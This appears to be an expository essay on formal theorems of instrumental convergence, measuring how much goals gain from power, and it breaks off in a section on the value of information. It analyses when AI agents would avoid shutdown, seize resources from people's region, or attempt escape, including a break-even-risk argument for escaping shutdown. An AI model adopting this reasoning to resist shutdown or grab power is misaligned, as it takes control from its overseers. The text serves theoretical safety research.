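# Formal measures of how much goals gain from power

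## Two questions about power: how many goals favour it, and by how much

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental goals. Final goals are things an agent values for their own sake, and instrumental goals are the means to them. A machine that counts grains of sand and a machine that looks for cancer cures have unrelated final goals, but both get further if they keep running, and both can use money and computing power. Many of these shared goals amount to gaining or keeping power, in the broad sense of an ability to influence what happens. The idea is central to arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence, since an agent with no wish to rule anyone might still take control away from people because control helps it achieve its other goals.

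The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that attaining certain instrumental values would increase an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. He indicates how widely this applies across goals, situations and agents, but not how large the increase is. An increase of a hundredth of a percentage point would satisfy the definition as well as one of fifty points. Bostrom also writes that, under a fairly wide range of conditions, even agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would care about it instrumentally "to some degree", but he doesn't specify the degree.

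Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits the thesis into two claims. The first is that certain things would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. He doubts that the second follows from the first, because agents care about several things at once. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He adds that even the second claim does not specify how much power an agent would pursue. Thorstad makes these points while rejecting a particular argument for AI catastrophe, but they hold whether or not that argument succeeds.

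For any position that confers power, we can ask what share of possible goals it serves better than the alternative, and how much better it serves a given goal. The best-known theorems on power-seeking answer the first question by counting the rearrangements of a goal that favour one option over another.

### States, rewards and values

Answering either question requires a model that measures numerically how good outcomes are. The usual choice is a Markov decision process, which consists of states (the situations an agent can be in), the actions open to the agent, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves its theorems in this setting.

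Alexander Turner's forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a small example in a deterministic environment. An agent begins at a start state with two actions. It can take candy and stay in that state for ever, or it can move to a state called "wait". From "wait" it can go on to either a chocolate bar or a hug, where it again stays for ever.

A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents what the agent wants. One goal might put candy at 0.2, chocolate at 0.9 and the hug at 0.4. Treating rewards as wants is an assumption, and Turner has since rejected it as a picture of trained AI systems. In May 2023 he added a note to the post, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". His objection is about the role reward actually plays in training. It does not affect the mathematics, which describes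 an agent that has a goal of this form and pursues it perfectly.

The agent receives a reward at every step. To add these rewards up, the model multiplies each one by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. At γ = 1/2, a reward one step away counts for half and a reward two steps away for a quarter. An agent with γ near 1 is patient. For a given goal, the optimal value of a state is the greatest expected discounted reward the agent can obtain from it. An agent that gets chocolate forever, with a reward of 0.9 at every step, has a total of 0.9/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1−γ) converts this total to a per-step value, which is 0.9 again. All values below are per-step values.

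The last component is a distribution over goals, which specifies how probable each reward function is. Turner's example uses an especially simple one, in which the states' rewards are independent and identically distributed (IID), each drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Turner grants that realistic tasks do not have IID rewards. The assumption expresses ignorance about which states the agent will like, and it simplifies the calculations.

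### The gain from power

Take a more powerful position A and an alternative B. "More powerful" can mean, for now, that A leaves more open, as waiting does compared with candy. The gain from power for one goal is the optimal value of A for that goal minus the optimal value of B:

G = V(A) − V(B)

For a very patient agent, the single step spent at "wait" hardly matters, so the gain from waiting is the larger of the chocolate and hug rewards, minus the candy reward. If a goal assigns 0.2 to candy, 0.9 to chocolate and 0.4 to the hug, the gain is 0.7. A second goal, with candy at 0.50, chocolate at 0.52 and the hug at 0.10, has a gain of only 0.02. A third, with candy at 0.8, chocolate at 0.3 and the hug at 0.5, has a gain of −0.3, so an agent with that goal should take the candy.

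The gain varies from goal to goal, so there is more than one way to summarise it over a distribution of goals. The *share of goals* is the probability that a goal drawn from the distribution has a positive gain. It counts the first and second goals equally, because both gains are positive. Turner and colleagues' "optimality probability", the probability that an action is optimal for a goal drawn from the distribution, is similar, but it counts both actions as optimal when they tie.

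The *average gain* is the mean of G over the distribution. In this mean, the first goal counts thirty-five times as much as the second, and the third goal's loss cancels part of the first goal's gain. The average gain also equals the difference between the average optimal values of the two positions. Turner and colleagues also define average optimal value and adjust it to get POWER, their measure of a state's power, so their paper has one quantity for each question.

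The *gain curve* gives, for each cost c, the share of goals whose gain exceeds c. At c = 0 it equals the share of goals as just defined, and it falls as c rises. It holds the most information of the three measures, because the other two can be calculated from it if it is extended to negative values of c to include losses.

### Candy now, or wait

In Turner's example, candy, chocolate and the hug are equally likely to have the highest reward, and two of the three can be reached only by waiting. So for 2/3 of goals, a very patient agent does better by waiting.

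The same assumptions also let us calculate how much goals gain from power on average. The highest of n independent uniform draws averages n/(n+1), a fact Turner also uses. An agent that can choose among all three end states therefore gets an average reward of 3/4 per step across goals. An agent restricted to candy gets 1/2, and an agent that has to wait gets 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

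An agent restricted to candy loses 1/4 on average compared with the free agent. This loss falls entirely on the 2/3 of goals for which candy is not the best state, so those goals gain an average of 1/4 divided by 2/3, or 3/8, from waiting. An agent that has to wait loses 3/4 − 2/3 = 1/12 on average compared with the free agent. This loss falls entirely on the 1/3 of goals for which candy is best, so those goals lose an average of 1/4 from waiting. Across all goals, the average gain from waiting is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6.

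An average gain of 1/6 on a scale from 0 to 1 is fairly modest, and it conceals a good deal of variation. For the gain curve, suppose that the candy reward is x. The better of two uniform draws exceeds x + c with probability 1 − (x + c)², and averaging this over the values of x from 0 to 1 − c (above which no reward is large enough) gives

share of goals with a gain above c = 2/3 − c + c³/3.

| Cost c, per step | Share of goals whose gain from waiting exceeds c |
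|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% |
| 0.1 | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 42.2% |
| 0.5 | 20.8% |
| 0.75 | 5.7% |

Once c reaches about 0.17, a majority of goals no longer favours waiting. The area under the curve between 0 and 1 is 1/4, which is the total gain of the goals that benefit from waiting, averaged over all goals. Subtracting the losses of the other goals, which average 1/12 over all goals, gives the overall average gain of 1/6.

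Both answers depend on how patient the agent is. For an agent with discount rate γ, the per-step value of waiting is (1−γ) times the reward of the "wait" state plus γ times the better of chocolate and hug. Averaged over goals, this value is 1/2 + γ/6, compared with 1/2 for candy, so the average gain from waiting is γ/6. The share of goals for which waiting is better is also 1/2 + γ/6. This share is 1/2 when the agent ignores the future (γ = 0) and rises to 2/3 as γ approaches 1, matching the end points Turner reports.

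In this example, then, the share is always exactly one half more than the average gain, and it would be easy to conclude that the first number is a stand-in for the second. It isn't. The relation comes from the uniform draw for candy: a number between 0 and 1 beats a uniform draw with a probability equal to the number itself. If every reward instead lay between 0.50 and 0.51, again uniformly, waiting would still be better for 2/3 of goals when the agent is very patient, and the average gain would be 1/600. (Whether agents with such goals really care less, or whether someone has only changed the units, is a separate problem, and a hard one.)

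### What an agent would give up

The literature does conflate the two questions. In his later post *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner asks how strong the effect is, "quantitatively", and answers with a share. The more options survival opens up relative to death, the larger the fraction of a goal's variants for which survival is optimal. With trillions of options on one side and few on the other, the fraction is close to one. This is a strong result about how widespread the incentive is, but it implies very little about how strong the incentive is in any one agent, because the count treats a goal with a gain of 0.02 the same as a goal with a gain of 0.7.

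The difference matters when an agent must give up some reward to gain power. Suppose that each step of waiting reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The agent with candy at 0.2 and chocolate at 0.9 waits, and is still 0.6 better off. The agent with candy at 0.50 and chocolate at 0.52 takes the candy. Both agents' goals are among the two-thirds that favour waiting, but that share doesn't affect either decision, because each agent acts on its own goal. The share is useful to an onlooker who doesn't know the agent's goal and wants to know how likely the agent is to have any incentive to wait. To work out how much reward the agent would give up, or what penalty would deter it, the onlooker also needs to know the size of the gain.

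Risk works in the same way, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) gives an extreme case in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He replaces per-step rewards with a utility for each final outcome, and he reads "most goals" as a claim about a random agent, whose utilities come from a distribution that does not favour any outcome in advance. In the strongest of his three grades of convergence, a random agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1. He proves that this grade holds when the position widens the agent's range of achievable probabilities in every direction. He points out that any such agent will also accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach that position, if the risk is small enough.

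The gain from power can be tiny even when almost all goals favour it. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and the less powerful position gives each a probability of one third. The more powerful position lets the agent shift one millionth of probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that is not indifferent among the outcomes prefers the more powerful position, so the share of goals that favour it is 100%. But if utilities lie between 0 and 1, no agent gains more than one millionth in expected utility.

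Tarsney thinks the exact share of goals that favour power matters fairly little to the risk of catastrophe, because a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough cause for worry. He would rather know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. Calculating that requires an account of the drawbacks and risks the agent would face and a well-justified distribution over its possible goals, both of which he leaves to future work.

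## What the theorems count, and why the size of the gain is missing

The 2/3 share in the candy example came from a uniform distribution over goals. Nobody knows what distribution the goals of a future AI system will come from, so Turner and colleagues looked for a result that doesn't require choosing one. They take a single goal, make every variant of it by exchanging rewards between states, and count how many variants favour the more powerful position.

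### The swap

A very patient agent that values candy at 0.8, chocolate at 0.3 and the hug at 0.5 takes the candy. If the rewards for candy and chocolate are swapped, the agent waits instead. The same swap turns every goal for which candy is strictly best into one that favours waiting, because it moves the highest reward to chocolate, which the agent can reach only by waiting. Swapping twice restores the original goal, so different goals remain different after one swap. The goals that favour candy therefore cannot outnumber the goals that favour waiting.

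The general version replaces single treats with policies, which are rules that pick an action in every state. For each policy, Turner and colleagues list how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's total discounted reward. The optimal value of a position is the highest total from any list available there. Position A *contains a copy* of position B if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every list available at B into one available at A. For instance, swapping "candy" and "chocolate" turns "candy for ever" into "chocolate for ever".

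Write R for a goal and φR for the same goal after the relabelling. Then

V_A(φR) ≥ V_B(R),

because an agent at A can follow the relabelled version of whatever it would have done at B. It is also true that

V_B(φR) ≤ V_A(R),

because everything on offer at B earns, under the relabelled goal, exactly what its copy at A earned under the original one. If R favours B, then V_B(R) is greater than V_A(R), and the two inequalities together make V_A(φR) greater than V_B(φR). So φR favours A.

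For the result to hold at every discount rate, the copy has to match the original step for step, and Turner and colleagues concede that these symmetries are hard to satisfy. Their main theorem is much easier to apply because it covers agents that maximise average reward per step, for which only the states where the agent finally settles matter. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost ends up in a single "game over" state, while a player who goes elsewhere can still reach thousands of other final states. Most reward functions over Pac-Man's states therefore favour not dying at once, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

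This convenience is a drawback if we want to measure the size of the gain. An agent that averages its reward over infinitely many steps loses nothing by taking a million steps to reach a better state, so this version of the theorem ignores any one-time loss from getting power, however large.

### Orbits, and a weak sense of "most"

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all reward functions made by permuting its rewards among the states. If three treats have rewards 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the orbit has six members. For a very patient agent, the gains from waiting are as follows.

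| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" goals when, in every orbit, at least as many variants strictly satisfy it as strictly violate it. They compare this to a vote in which ties abstain. Their definition is weaker than the usual meaning of "most" because the two counts can be equal. In general, the definition implies only that at least half of each orbit does no worse at A than at B. When A also has an extra option that is uniquely best for some goal, they prove that the reverse inequality does not hold for "most" goals. Because "most" refers to every orbit, this guarantees only that more variants strictly favor A than strictly favor B in at least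 one orbit.

The count also gives each variant equal weight. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some variants than others, and adds in its discussion that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. These points don't affect the proof, but they limit what we can infer from the count about a particular system.

Turner and colleagues apply the same kind of count to POWER, their measure of how much a position lets an agent achieve on average. Although POWER measures size, the theorem only counts the cases in which one position has more POWER than the other, regardless of how much more.

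### From one copy to n copies

The paper's discussion raises the question of whether a theorem that holds through a million different exchanges guarantees more pronounced incentives than a theorem that holds through one. Turner answered this in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If A contains n separate copies of B, every goal that favours B has n different partners that favour A. Goals favouring A then outnumber goals favouring B by at least n to 1, so A is optimal for at least n/(n+1) of every orbit.

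In the candy example, n is 2 because candy can trade rewards with chocolate or with the hug, so the bound is 2/3. Turner also imagines an environment where dying leaves one option and living leaves 10^53, so staying alive is optimal for at least 10^53/(10^53 + 1) of the variants of any goal. He conjectures a slightly tighter bound for cases where the numbers of options don't divide evenly. With 2 options after death and 51 in life, the proven bound is 25/26 and the conjectured bound is 51/53.

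Turner sums up by writing that instrumental convergence "strengthens proportionally" to the ratio between the agent's control if it survives and its control if it dies. Here "strengthens" means that the odds that a variant picked at random from the orbit favours survival grow in proportion to that ratio.

The bound is also weaker than it looks, because it counts ties in favour of A. Suppose an environment has 1,000 states, the agent could settle only in the three treats, and it cares only about being in one particular state. The orbit of this goal has 1,000 members, one for each state the agent might want. If the agent is very patient, two members favour waiting, one favours candy, and the other 997 are indifferent because they place no value on any state where the agent could settle. Waiting is therefore optimal for 999 of the 1,000 members, well above 2/3, but it benefits only two. Turner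 conjectures that the bound holds without counting ties for *almost* all reward functions, which allows exceptions like this one.

### What the swap implies about size

The inequalities behind the swap do contain some information about size, and we can extract it by subtracting one from the other:

G(φR) ≥ −G(R).

If a goal loses Δ by being at A rather than B, its partner gains at least Δ. In the table, the goal with candy at 0.8 and chocolate at 0.3 loses 0.3 from waiting, and its partner, with those rewards swapped, gains 0.5. Every loss in an orbit is offset by a gain at least as large, so the average gain over the orbit is never negative.

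Even when most goals gain, rare but enormous losses could outweigh those gains. The swap rules this out for averages over an orbit, but it doesn't guarantee that the average gain exceeds any positive amount. If A is only a relabelled B, the average gain is exactly zero. If A offers more than a copy of B, the average gain depends on how different the extra options are, which the theorem's conditions don't restrict.

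In the candy example the extra option is a whole new treat, and the average gain from waiting over the orbit is a third of the distance between the highest and lowest rewards (1/6 for the rewards in the table). Suppose the extra option is instead a gamble that yields the hug with probability one in a million and chocolate otherwise, so that waiting leads to a choice between this gamble and chocolate for certain. For an agent that can reach nothing else, the theorem still applies, including its clause about extra options, because the gamble is uniquely best for any goal that ranks the hug above chocolate and chocolate above candy. But the gain from waiting is now the chocolate reward, minus the candy reward, plus at most a millionth of the difference between hug and chocolate. Over the six variants in the table the first two terms cancel, and the average gain is a sixth of a millionth. Waiting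 is better in three of the variants and worse in the other three. It is better in most variants only in orbits whose two lowest rewards are almost equal.

The n/(n+1) bound is no more informative here, because it depends on the ratio between the numbers of options. Turner points out that it stays at 2/3 if candy branches into two end states and waiting into four. But for a very patient agent with independent uniform rewards, the average gain falls from 1/6 to 4/5 − 2/3, or 2/15. With 1,000 end states on one side and 2,000 on the other, waiting is still better for exactly 2/3 of goals, but the average gain is about 0.0005, because the best of 1,000 draws is so close to 1 that another thousand can add very little.

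Multiplying every reward by 0.001 shows the same thing more clearly, since it shrinks every gain a thousandfold but leaves every vote and share unchanged. If this is only a change of units, the size of a gain means something only when compared with something else the same agent cares about. The theorems lack that comparison too. If waiting carries a penalty of 0.4 per step, which stays attached to waiting when the treats swap rewards, only two of the six agents in the table still wait.

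One of Turner's own qualifications bears on the size of the gain. His results assume that the agent acts optimally. He says he can relax this to ε-optimality, where the agent may fall short of the best possible value by up to ε, but that ε "may be extremely small". He doesn't elaborate, but the reason is easy to reconstruct. An agent that tolerates a shortfall of 0.05 need not wait if waiting would gain it only 0.02. For every variant in an orbit that favors power to keep doing so, ε has to be smaller than the smallest gain among those variants, and the theorems allow that gain to be arbitrarily close to zero. A guarantee for agents with a larger tolerance would need a minimum gain, which the swap doesn't provide.

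### Decision-makers without goals

Turner's 2023 warning about the candy post also appears at the top of *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. There he adds that real policies are not optimal, and that reward is usually used in training to provide the gradients that update a network. If trained systems don't fit the model, there is no reward function to compute a gain from, and estimating the size of the gain requires some other description of what the system is trying to do.

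Turner recommends his follow-up paper with Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, as more realistic in this respect. It replaces the optimal agent with any procedure that takes in a parameter and makes a decision. The parameter may be a utility function, the reward in a training run, or a number. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if some permutation turns every parameter that makes A more probable into one that makes B more probable. By the same counting argument as before, if n such permutations always give distinct results, then in every orbit at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A.

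Many kinds of procedure qualify. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, Pac-Man can die, get a cherry or get an apple. A player who maximises utility over these three outcomes is retargetable from death to fruit. So is a player who picks an outcome at random, whatever the parameter, but not one who always picks death. They also examine the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where far more screens lie outside the first room than inside it. A procedure that maximises the reward of the screen it will see at step 1,000 leaves the room under most reward functions, but a learning algorithm too weak to find the exit isn't retargetable in this way.

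The random player survives with probability 2/3 under every parameter, so 100% of parameters favour survival even though the player has no preference for it. A share obtained this way can't measure how much anyone gains, because the framework doesn't require the player to have values. The share also doesn't bound how much more likely survival is than the alternative. A parameter under which the system survives 51% of the time counts as much as one under which it always survives. When Turner and Tadepalli write that a proportionally larger set of outcomes brings "proportionally strong orbit-level incentives", the strength is again a ratio of counts.

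### Resources and what they are worth

In an older line of work that doesn't involve counting, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016, *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*) model a world of separate regions. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region, and its utility is the sum of these values. It can use resources from one region in another. They want to know whether an agent that doesn't care about some region, such as the one where people live, would leave it alone.

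They prove that it would not, under two conditions. The agent must gain at least as many resources from the region as it uses to take them, and those resources must let it do better elsewhere, even slightly, than it could without any outside resources. A further theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let Δu be the largest difference the region's state could make to the agent's utility. If the improvement elsewhere exceeds Δu, every optimal strategy still includes taking resources from the region.

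For a single goal, this does compare a gain with what the agent gives up to get it. But the gain is a condition of the theorem, so whoever applies the theorem has to supply it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also write that most agents will have "a strong incentive" to gather resources. They support this with estimates of available energy, on the order of 10^7 joules of sunlight per square metre of land per day and 10^8 joules of chemical energy in the biomass on an average square metre. These figures don't measure how much the energy is worth to an agent, which depends on the agent's goal.

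Their toy example, the Bit Universe, is simple enough that we can calculate the missing number. Its regions consist of bits, and the agent wants 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and yields a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are two regions of 1,000 bits. The agent's favourite region is all 0s, and the people's region is all 1s. The agent starts with no energy and values each 1 in its favourite region at 1.

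Without touching the people's region, the agent can at best burn 500 of its own bits and flip the other 500. If it burns the people's bits instead, it can flip all 1,000. An agent indifferent to the people's region therefore gains 500, half of its maximum utility. An agent that values each 1 in that region at w has a Δu of 1,000w, so by the theorem it will take the resources whenever w is below 0.5. If the agent's favourite region had started as all 1s, the gain would have been zero. The same resources can double an agent's utility or add nothing to it, depending on how much of its goal is left to achieve.

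### Trained agents

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address the objection that training selects an agent's goals, so they are not random variants. They consider all the reward functions that would make the agent's behaviour in training optimal, and assume the agent ends up with one of these at random. In the game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the end of the level during training, this set includes a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end of the level.

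They then place the agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training, and offer it a choice between shutting down and carrying on. Rewards in states the agent never visited had no influence on its behaviour in training, so permuting them gives another goal compatible with training. Swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a *recurrent* state, which the agent can reach and keep coming back to, turns a goal that favoured shutdown into one that favours carrying on. With n suitable recurrent states, at least n/(n+1) of the goals compatible with training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. More recurrent states qualify as the agent becomes more patient, so this lower bound rises with the discount rate.

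The proof uses only which of two returns is larger, but the model also lets us calculate the difference. The agent collects the reward for shutdown once, but it collects the reward of a recurrent state at every visit. Suppose the discount rate is 0.99 and the agent can go to a recurrent state at once and stay there. Its discounted visits add up to 100. A goal that assigns 1 to shutdown, 0.005 to the recurrent state and 0 to everything else favours shutdown by 1 to 0.5 (leaving out a factor of 0.99 common to all these figures). Swapping the two rewards gives the partner goal, which favours carrying on by 100 to 0.005. Carrying on instead of shutting down therefore loses 0.5 under the first goal and gains almost 100 under its partner.

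This large minimum gain comes from the assumption that an agent receives the reward for being shut down only once. In the model of Turner and colleagues, an agent in a terminal state stays there and receives its reward at every step. Under that convention, the goal would lose 99.5 by carrying on and its partner would gain 99.5. Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax or test, including non-negative rewards, a high discount factor and the random choice of a goal. For readers interested in the size of the gain, the one-off shutdown reward belongs on that list too.

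### Biases in random desires

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical about convergence, but he also measures probabilities. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he imagines a superintelligence called Sia, draws her desires at random, and asks whether she has a better than 1/n chance of choosing a given act from a menu of n. This requires less than a majority, since with ten acts an 11% chance is enough.

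Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve Sia's present desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources as such. He also proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each of them, so the existence of desires that favour an act does not show a bias towards it.

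Like Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Gallow separates the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that an agent is likely to pursue it. He writes that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but that he values the wealth less than the time it would take to acquire. This comparison depends on how much he values each, but his test for Sia shows only which act comes out best, not by how much.

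The lack of a measure becomes apparent when the biases Gallow describes in *Instrumental Convergence?* conflict. For example, an act that opens up more choices later may also leave more to chance. When a reader raised a case like this in a discussion of the draft, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

### Tarsney's four relations, and a floor for one of them

One definition of power, due to Tarsney, does give a positive lower bound. His framework assumes at least three possible final outcomes. An agent at a given position can choose among lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. The more lotteries the agent can bring about, the more power it has, and Tarsney gives four precise definitions of "more".

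The simplest is *inclusion*, where position A has more power than B if it offers every lottery that B offers and at least one more. No agent can do worse at A, since it can always choose the lottery it would have chosen at B. Some agents do strictly better. The lotteries at B form a convex set, so for any lottery outside that set, some utility function ranks it above everything at B, and so do all utility functions close enough to that one. A random agent has some chance of having one of these utility functions. All other agents either gain as well or are indifferent and toss a coin, so a random agent is more likely to choose A. How much more likely depends on the distribution over goals, and Tarsney leaves that calculation for later. The smallest possible gain is zero, for any agent whose favourite lottery was already available at B.

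*Interiority* is a stricter relation. It requires every lottery available at B to lie in the interior of the set available at A. Tarsney's strongest grade of convergence is based on this relation.

The other two relations require only that A offer relabelled versions of B's lotteries, rather than the same lotteries. Under *permuted inclusion*, a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B, by the same symmetry as in the swap. Tarsney shows that the agent isn't always more likely to choose A. In his example, B gives three outcomes probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while A offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). An agent prefers A if it ranks the second outcome above the first, and B if it ranks the first above the second, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either.

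The sizes of the gains and losses are less even. If the two outcomes differ in utility by k, an agent that prefers A gains k/3 by going to A, while an agent that prefers B would lose only k/6. Averaged over each goal and its mirror image, the gain is k/12, even though the share shows no advantage.

Under *permuted interiority*, the relabelled lotteries must lie strictly inside the set on offer at A, which makes a random agent more likely to choose A than B. Tarsney's proof finds a borderline agent that is indifferent between B and the relabelled copy of B. Since the copy lies strictly inside A, that agent can find something better there, so it prefers A to B. Some agents with similar utilities also prefer A to B, even though they slightly prefer B to its copy. Without these agents, equal shares would favour A and B. Other agents can still lose by choosing A. Suppose B gives four outcomes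 probabilities of 10%, 10%, 40% and 40%, while A gives 40%, 40%, 10% and 10% and lets the agent move up to one percentage point of probability between outcomes. An agent that assigns utility 1 to the last two outcomes and 0 to the others gets 0.80 at B and at most 0.21 at A.

| Relation | What a random agent does | Smallest gain for any goal |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | More likely to choose A | Zero |
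| Interiority | Chooses A with probability 1 | A fixed fraction of the goal's utility range |
| Permuted inclusion | At least as likely to choose A | Can be a loss |
| Permuted interiority | More likely to choose A | Can be a loss |

The entry for interiority extends Tarsney's proof by a few steps. To prove that an agent always chooses A, he takes the agent's best lottery at B and notes that every lottery within some small distance of it is available at A. The agent can therefore move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, which makes it strictly better off. His proof ends there, but if we know the distance, we also know how much probability the agent can move.

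Call the distance d, measured in the ordinary way between two lists of probabilities. Taking an amount q from one outcome and adding it to another changes two entries in the list by q each, which is a distance of q√2. The agent can therefore move q = d/√2, or about 0.71d. Its best use of this is to move probability from the outcome it likes least to the one it likes most. (There is always enough to move, since every list within distance d is a genuine lottery with no negative probabilities.) The gain is at least

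G ≥ (d/√2) × (highest utility − lowest utility).

Because each set of lotteries is closed and bounded, a single d works for every lottery at B, and hence for every goal. If d is 0.1, each agent gains at least 7% of the difference between its best and worst outcomes. Rescaling a goal changes both sides of the inequality equally, so this result still holds after the multiplication by 0.001 that kept the other theorems from bounding the size of the gain.

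The floor can still be very low, as it is for the agent that could shift only a millionth of probability. And Tarsney thinks real choices will rarely if ever satisfy interiority, because most actions close off something that their alternatives leave open.

He does suggest survival as an approximate case. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, the one that results from its doing nothing, while a surviving agent could usually get that lottery and many close to it. The minimum an agent gains by surviving then depends on how far it could shift the probabilities of outcomes. That minimum is close to zero for an agent that could hardly influence anything. As the agent's influence approaches the ability to bring about any outcome, the minimum rises to nearly the whole difference in value, by the agent's own preferences, between its favorite outcome and what would happen without it.

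## The gain for a single goal: gaps in attainable value and the risk they justify

When we know an agent's goal, we can calculate what it gains from power without a distribution over goals or a count of variants. The gap V(A) − V(B) has the same unit as the agent's rewards, so we can read it as the most reward the agent would give up to be at A instead of B.

Suppose being at A is worth 0.02 more per step. With a discount rate of 0.99, this adds up to 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2 over all future steps, so the agent would give up to 2 all at once to be at A. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that equals two steps of the best possible reward. With a discount rate of 0.999 it equals twenty, so a patient agent will give up a lot of reward at once for a small but lasting improvement.

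The gap also has a ceiling, which depends on how easily the agent could get to A later. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a two-way version of this. Suppose an agent at B can be sure of reaching A in k steps. At worst it earns nothing on the way and then does whatever it would have done at A, so V(B) is at least γ^k × V(A). With rewards between 0 and 1, the gap per step is then at most

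1 − γ^k.

If the journey takes ten steps, the gap for any goal is at most about 0.096 at a discount rate of 0.99, or about 0.01 at 0.999. Power is therefore worth much to a patient agent only if it is slow or impossible to regain. The candy in the earlier example meets this condition because an agent that takes it never leaves, and destruction meets it too.

### Break-even risk

We can remove the unit by dividing the gap by another difference in the same agent's values. We can choose that difference by considering the small risk that Tarsney expects agents to accept for power. Suppose an agent can either accept position B or try for the more powerful position A, with a probability p of ending up with a bad outcome o. Tarsney doesn't calculate how small p must be for trying to be worthwhile, but we can derive this from the expected utilities.

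Let u(A) and u(B) be the highest expected utilities the agent can get from the two positions. Trying for A is better if

(1 − p) × u(A) + p × u(o) > u(B).

Rearranging gives

p < (u(A) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(o)).

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the largest probability of o that the agent would accept. It stays the same if we replace the utility function u with c × u + d, where c is positive, because d cancels in both differences and c cancels in the fraction. The break-even risk therefore measures something about the agent's preferences that doesn't depend on the numbers we use to represent them.

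| u(A) | u(B) | u(o) | Gap between A and B | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 100% |

The agent in the first row would accept a one-in-three chance of the worst outcome, while the agent in the second would refuse a one-in-fifty chance.

The second and third rows have the same gap but very different break-even risks, because the agent in the third row would lose little if the attempt failed. If G is the gap and L is that loss, u(B) − u(o), the break-even risk is G/(G + L). When L is zero, as in the last row, the agent will accept any risk short of certain failure. For example, if an agent expects to be shut down whether it does nothing or tries to escape and fails, even a small gain from escaping makes the attempt worthwhile, however unlikely it is to succeed.

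Under Tarsney's interiority relation, the gain is at least d/√2 times the difference in value between a goal's best and worst outcomes. The break-even risk is the gain divided by a number no larger than that difference, so it is also at least d/√2. With d = 0.1, every agent with any preferences would accept a 7% risk of any outcome, including its worst, for this gain.

These results apply to agents that maximise expected utility. Tarsney calls this a substantive assumption, and he is sceptical of the argument that optimisation would eliminate agents that violate it. The probability in the formula is also the agent's own estimate, so an agent that thinks its chance of failure is 1% when it is really 40% will take gambles that its break-even risk would rule out if the estimate were accurate.

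Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines "proportional regret" as the value an agent loses by following a policy, divided by the difference between the best and worst values available to it. Rescaling or shifting the values also leaves this ratio unchanged. If a very patient agent values candy at 0.2, chocolate at 0.9 and the hug at 0.4, taking the candy loses 0.7 out of a possible 0.7, or 100%. If the values are 0.50, 0.52 and 0.10, taking the candy loses 0.02 out of 0.42, or about 5%.

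Turner also proves a limit on this loss for an agent that starts with the wrong policy. If a supervisor installs the best policy for the right goal after t steps, and the agent can then return to its starting point within k steps, it loses at most 1 − γ^(t+k) of the value at stake, whatever that goal is. With a discount rate γ of 0.99, an agent that follows the wrong policy for ten steps and takes ten more to return loses at most 18%. Turner admits that it is unrealistic to assume the supervisor can install the best policy.

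### Free information and other free options

Decision theorists were calculating gains of this kind long before anyone applied them to machines. The best-known result concerns information. An agent can choose an act now, or it can first see the result of an experiment that costs nothing. The value of information is

average over results of (expected utility of the best act given that result) − (expected utility of the best act now).

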